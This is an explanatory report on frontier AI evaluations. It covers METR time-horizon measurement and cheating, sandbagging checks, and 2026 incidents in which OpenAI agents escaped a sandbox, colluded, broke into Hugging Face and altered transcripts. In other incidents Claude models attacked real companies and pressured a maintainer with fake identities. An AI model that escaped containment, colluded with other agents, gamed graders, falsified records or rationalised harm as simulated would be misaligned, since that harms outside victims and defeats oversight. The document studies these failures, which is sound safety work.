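This limits the test's use for screening. Suppose a developer decides that any model with a horizon under 20 hours can skip further testing. If the test has hardly any tasks that long, a model with an 18-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon will both pass almost every task. The developer can still use the test to clear weak models, including any that would fail Anthropic's old 2–8 hour checkpoint, but not to tell which of the strongest models have horizons above 20 hours.

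Near the top of the scale, the estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve extends further into long tasks, where there is little data to correct it.

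A few tasks can change a score just as much. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of AI research problems that suited the model. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers.

### The trend is more reliable than the level

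Critics say the confidence intervals are too wide to be useful for comparing models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

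That reanalysis kept METR's choice of tasks, which also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for models as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get steadily harder. A model therefore has to improve much more to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks than from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

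The trend may be enough for forecasting. But a developer deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know that model's level, and an error by a factor of two matters a great deal.

### How cheating changes a score

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did this in 14 of 385 runs, or about 4%. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 45 minutes with those runs counted as failures. Counting them as successes raised it by more than a third, to about 3 hours 48 minutes.

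Seven months later, in June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated, so the measurement was almost useless.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
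|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR's usual rule is to count every cheat as a failure. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so this rule can understate the model's ability, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

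METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond competing models. The conclusion may well have been right, but the argument for it was much weaker than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Testers measure a new model partly to find out whether it has broken the trend, so they can't rely on the trend when the measurement fails.

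CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has found the same problem. It searched the records of its past agent evaluations and reported in December 2025 that some models had found existing solutions and others had passed the automated grading without doing the intended work. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some cyber tasks without being prompted to. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. The institute concluded that a model's training probably has a large effect on cheating, so developers may be able to reduce it. The problem was already well known more than a year earlier, but developers have not yet solved it.

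### Broken tasks, refusals and poor elicitation

Other faults make a model look weaker than it is. METR looked through failed runs from an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model did not have. Excluding them raised the final model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR noted that this correction is biased upwards because its staff had looked for faults only where the model failed.

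With the seven tasks removed and the cheating counted as success, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes. The choice of rules could nearly double the score. None of these figures came close to the 20-hour limit, so the choice didn't affect METR's conclusion, but it could determine whether a model nearer the limit scored above or below it.

Broken tasks are common even in carefully built tests. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and updated another 53, together about 40%. Some only needed a better estimate of how long they take a human. Others had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy.

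A model can fail a test because the task is impossible. UK AISI misconfigured one cyber test so that no model could solve it, and one model's attempts to cheat set off a security alert at the institute, though no information leaked. Judged by score alone, the result would have looked like an ordinary failure, but it was no evidence about the model's hacking ability.

In a separate review of 6,390 transcripts, UK AISI found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol using a version without the usual safeguards, which should have reduced refusals.

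Elicitation can have a larger effect than either. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own programming software, and estimated a horizon below one hour. In METR's software, the same model reached 2 hours 42 minutes. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but METR thought they were reasonably comparable. METR suspected that the model did worse in Codex because OpenAI had built that software for a different kind of work. Letting the model use more tokens helped less. METR allowed up to 32 million per attempt, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

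### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

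Evaluation awareness is most damaging to tests of behaviour. In an alignment evaluation, researchers might give a model the chance to deceive its user. If the model doesn't, they would like to conclude that it wouldn't in ordinary use either, but that conclusion is less reliable if the model identified the situation as artificial.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model's awareness that it is being tested. A capture-the-flag task is obviously an exercise, but knowing this does not give a model hacking skills it lacks, so a high score earned without cheating is still good evidence of ability. A model that believes its targets are simulated may even be more willing to attack them, which would bring its score closer to the most it can do. Awareness makes an ability score less reliable mainly when the model has some reason to do badly.

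In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied simulated versions of a UK cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model frequently reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

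### Evidence of sandbagging

According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK institute reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Apollo Research has since found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose in its tests, so the finding about spontaneous sandbagging is out of date. Neither result shows how often sandbagging lowers scores in an ordinary capability test.

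METR has checked for sandbagging (strategic underperformance) by reading models' written reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not sandbagging. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor read 51 transcripts and flagged seven, which METR staff judged to be false alarms. The staff read another 30 themselves and found no sign of sandbagging.

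That check was useful but small. On an earlier set of artificial examples, the monitor had caught 79% of the sandbagging. If a model sandbagged in 3% of its runs, a monitor with that success rate would have an almost 30% chance of finding nothing in 51 transcripts. METR called its own evidence weak. It also relied on other reasons to doubt that the model had hidden much, including that the score was in line with other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations.

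### How testers check their results

Reading transcripts is the best-supported remedy for cheating. METR's monitor caught 95% of known examples from other models, but 13 of the 27 alarms it raised on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false, so people still had to make the final decision. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and recommends using AI to search the full set of transcripts. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat.

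Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Testers can also prevent some cheating in advance. CAISI suggests closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in each task, and agreeing on common rules for each benchmark so that different testers' scores are comparable. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, but it has not published a measurement of how much clearer rules help.

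Repeated runs show whether a model can do a task consistently or only got lucky once. They do less to reduce uncertainty in the overall time horizon. METR thinks the largest source of that uncertainty is the choice of tasks, and rerunning the same 228 tasks does not make them more representative.

Human baselines are imprecise too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no person has finished a task, staff estimate the time, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, so the evidence was weakest at the task lengths the best models had reached.

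A different kind of test can catch errors that all of these checks miss. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and people graded the results. Together, the model and an early version of it made five attempts at each project and failed every time, as GPT-5 had. Ten failures on two projects are not much data, but they fit well with a horizon of under three hours.

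Pre-release tests may be unable to show whether a model misbehaves less or has become better at hiding it. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have become better at avoiding detection. Telling whether it had would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

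METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes investigations inside AI companies, covering past incidents, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR studied the last of these at Anthropic this autumn. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the published version of the study as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. The study would be hard to repeat for every new model because it took several months, whereas METR can usually measure a time horizon in a week or two.

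## OpenAI's July 2026 test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a routine cyber test got past the limits on their network access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved.

### The ExploitGym benchmark

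The models were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers had published in May with help from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws that software makers had already fixed. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

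To pass, a model must both find the text and use the flaw it was given. A second AI model reads the transcript and decides whether the first used that flaw. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the text in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120, so its score would have been 75% higher without this check.

Wang and colleagues did not have a working solution for every task, and they warned that some might be impossible. They ran their main tests with the developers' safety filters off. When they switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any attack, so a score with the filters on would not have measured its ability. OpenAI left its filters off in July for the same reason.

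### How OpenAI meant to isolate the test

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python and a way to install software packages. An open internet connection would have let the agents look up answers or attack outside systems, so OpenAI used an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the containers. Wang and colleagues had used a similar arrangement, with a short list of approved sources.

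The containers were separate but shared a package service, which needed internet access to fetch packages. Many runs also used the same login to the service. An agent that could misuse it would be able to reach the internet and contact other agents. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that the models got past the network limits this way, using previously unknown flaws in the service.

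For the July tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let many run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### Two months of warning signs

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
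|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package service during training, and began leaving notes there for one another | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service during an ExploitGym run | Responders investigated an alert and let the run continue |
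| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Cyber tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on the 19th | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect them to Hugging Face and disclose the incident on the 21st |

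The first signs came from tasks OpenAI had accidentally broken. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access to open them. It tried to get access through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file for its task and left a note asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

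A tool that monitored OpenAI's network raised the alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. No one opened a security incident until a week later, after an outage.

OpenAI then fixed the weakness it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. But OpenAI restarted the tests with the research model, which it had trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

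Over the following days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. Instead, Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

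### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI gives several reasons, starting with impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

METR and Redwood researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended flaw. That is more than the share no model had solved, but both figures could be right because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check which flaw a model had used. A model could have passed one of these tasks by exploiting a different flaw.

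Agents rarely gave up on these tasks. OpenAI found that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. This made the test more informative but also more dangerous.

The shared service then let agents with separate problems work together. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents also adopted each other's goals. In one case, an agent concluded that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but did it anyway after another agent posted "GO". A few agents recognised the activity as unethical and refused to join.

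OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on.

The last cause was poor communication inside the company. The team that saw agents using a message board in late May did not make clear to the leaders who handled the July outage how important this was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

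Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did stop its tests in July, but it restarted them after repairing the service. The people who decided to restart them treated the problem as a security flaw in one piece of software. If they had known that the model had learned to look for ways out, repairing the service would not have seemed like enough.

### Why the test also failed as a measurement

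OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that this was mostly not the motive. Within hours of setting up the new message board (under four, according to Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without solving it.

But the agents had been told they would fail unless they used the intended flaw, and some had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the second check. They expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject the cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, so they could make the cheat look like an honest solution. OpenAI had not implemented the second check, so the agents could have submitted the text on the first day and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)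 acknowledges that the effort did not improve their scores.

A pass in this run could therefore mean that an agent had solved the task, used a different flaw or copied the answer from the message board. Failures were almost as hard to interpret, because some agents had spent their time on joint cheating projects and others had deliberately risked their own tasks in experiments that might help the group. Because the attempts were not independent, the results also could not show what one agent would achieve by itself.

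Testers usually resolve such problems by reading transcripts, but the agents had interfered with those too. They developed a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

The missing check would have made the scores more meaningful, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents already believed the check existed.

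The intrusion provided evidence of the models' abilities. OpenAI concluded that they could find and use new ways into real systems without seeing the source code, an ability ExploitGym does not test. Some people online dismissed the story as marketing, and Willison replied that Hugging Face would have had to be part of the conspiracy. However, there is no good way to compare the result of the intrusion with another model's, because nobody had set a budget for the attack and hundreds of agents contributed to it.

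### Testing with some of the safeguards on

The July test lacked several protections that OpenAI's public products have. Those products have filters that block dangerous cyber requests, which must be off for a test of hacking ability. But they also have standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second AI model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for much of its internal work, but not for these tests.

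After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In early experiments, using the instructions and agent software from OpenAI's public products reduced this tendency more than 100-fold.

The same model can therefore be far more dangerous in a capability test than in the product customers use, so the test environment needs stronger protections.

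The finding also suggests that testers do not have to remove every safeguard at once. An instruction to stay inside the test should not stop a model from attacking a target inside it, and a monitor that does not intervene should not affect the score. The instructions might still make a model more cautious and lower its score, but OpenAI has not published figures on that. Someone who stole the model would also leave the instructions out. Testers still need some runs without the instructions, but they could limit those runs to the most isolated environment.

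Even a hundredfold reduction would not be enough by itself. Applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, it would still have left about seven. The real number might have been lower, because fewer agents would have found and used the message board, but one agent was enough to start it.

### The redesigned environment

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off all outbound network access for runs in this research environment. It required every run to use a small virtual machine for stronger isolation, and later removed the package service from the environment. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model. Staff then decided case by case which work could resume, and even the lower-risk cyber tests did not restart automatically.

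The new design assumes that any single part may fail, so high-risk runs have two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. Neither the agent nor a compromised service should be able to change the rules. These runs have no direct or indirect route to the internet, although some can use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content.

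Independent layers are valuable because their failure rates multiply. If an agent had a 1% chance of getting past each of two layers, and the failures were unrelated, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. The benefit disappears if both layers depend on the same service. The risk also grows with the number of agents in a test. Even with independent layers, if 10,000 agents each tried once, there would be a 63% chance that at least one escaped.

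OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, responders let a run continue after confirming that the activity was real.

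OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so the activity was easier to catch than something new would be. Someone would also have had to act on the earlier alert for it to help.

OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would give agents an acceptable way to finish when a task is impossible. The company is also training models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

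In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's move to offline environments and large-scale tests in which its strongest models attacked the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better to find such weaknesses in a planned exercise, but the results also show how hard these models are to contain.

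### Criticism and outside review

Outsiders complained early on that OpenAI was explaining too little. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Greenblatt, one of the later investigators, had posted a list of 13 points to explore. In August, OpenAI published answers to many of the questions about what the agents had done.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI was treating a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one, and objected that the technical report included almost none of the models' or the employees' reasoning. That objection is a little unfair about the models, because OpenAI quoted their reasoning at length in a post published the same day, but it is fair about the employees. OpenAI still has not explained why its staff thought it was safe to let the run continue on 27 June, and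 an outside reader needs that explanation to judge whether the new rules would change the decision.

OpenAI named misaligned behaviour as a cause of the incident and changed its training as well as its network. Stronger isolation was the change it could make fastest, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

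OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and its own response. It could also remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing the *Brief independent investigation*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but stood by their conclusions. They said that, apart from cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

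The investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis of roughly 1,300 very long transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers, so they could not test whether it would have behaved differently with solvable tasks or a clear way to stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which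 agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests.

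## Cyber tests connected to the live internet, by mistake and on purpose

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach Hugging Face, but in other cyber tests in 2026 the internet connection was open. At Anthropic this was a mistake that went unnoticed for months, while at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) it was normal practice. In both cases, Claude models attacked real targets.

### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

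Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found three incidents involving six runs. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI.

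Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag task, which meant finding text hidden on a made-up target. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden text, so a model that came across a real company's website had no instruction to leave it alone.

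The two companies could have caught the mistake with ordinary checks, such as testing every route to the internet before starting, monitoring the runs live, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single protection, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security. It had moved about 150 product engineers to that and related work and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but the effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

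### How three models reacted

The most serious harm occurred in a task where the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live business data. It also deleted records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

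Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

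The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then found that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the company was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic found it mildly encouraging that the newest of the three models had behaved best, though it warned against reading much into three separate incidents. But in later experiments, Anthropic restarted the research model from points in its transcript, and the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

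### The fourth incident and the wider scan

The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, running in another environment built by Irregular, had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

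Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, although there were only four. A bigger concern is that the reviewer and the models under review were both Claude. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning included an argument that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated that argument as sound.

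### The UK institute's test

The UK institute deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a human attacker would have it and that agents needed it to download tools. The institute had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world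 harm.

One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind. As in OpenAI's July test, runs that should have been independent could affect one another.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. The institute later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

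Errors in the test contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The institute had not told them to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also admitted accepting the risk of internet access for earlier models and being too slow to reconsider as models improved.

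| | Anthropic and Irregular | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the testers told the models | That they had no internet access | Nothing to forbid using the internet |
| Runs with attacks or other unsanctioned actions | 7, across four incidents | 10 |
| How the testers found out | A review of old transcripts | An alert about network traffic |
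| Known harm | Break-ins at outside organisations, stolen credentials and deleted records | None found |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its UK runs, while Anthropic's July review found six bad runs in 141,006. The two rates aren't comparable because Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have reached the internet, and most of its cyber tests are offline. Its total doesn't measure how often a model attacks outsiders when it has internet access.

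### Replaying the UK attack

To find out why Mythos 5 had attacked, the institute recreated the situation in a simulation. During long tasks, testers periodically replace an agent's history with a summary so that it fits in the model's context window. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

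The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

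Telling the model the facts therefore made no measurable difference, while a direct prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%. A 12% rate is still much too high for a test on the live internet, but it isn't an estimate for a fresh run, because every sample began with the model about to attack.

Mythos 5's arguments for carrying on were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion at least sometimes, so the researchers think the model was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, most likely because it favoured completing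 the task.

They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

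The newer Claude models look far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks because its main reason for not completing attacks was practical obstacles, rather than concerns about harm or scope. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome those obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of its runs.

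Anthropic ran its own simulation based on the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did in about 30%. The UK figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two groups used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both sets of results could be accurate. But the gap is so large that neither set is a good estimate of how often a model would misbehave elsewhere.

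### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic had told its models to attack a target and had given them false information about where they were. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal, and thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

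By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its security and its models. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. The faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

The best evidence for biased reasoning came from showing the outputs of Mythos 5's commands to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to treat the outputs as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. In Anthropic's replays, making the simulation less plausible barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.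 Studies of the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence of bias.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have been more effective with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

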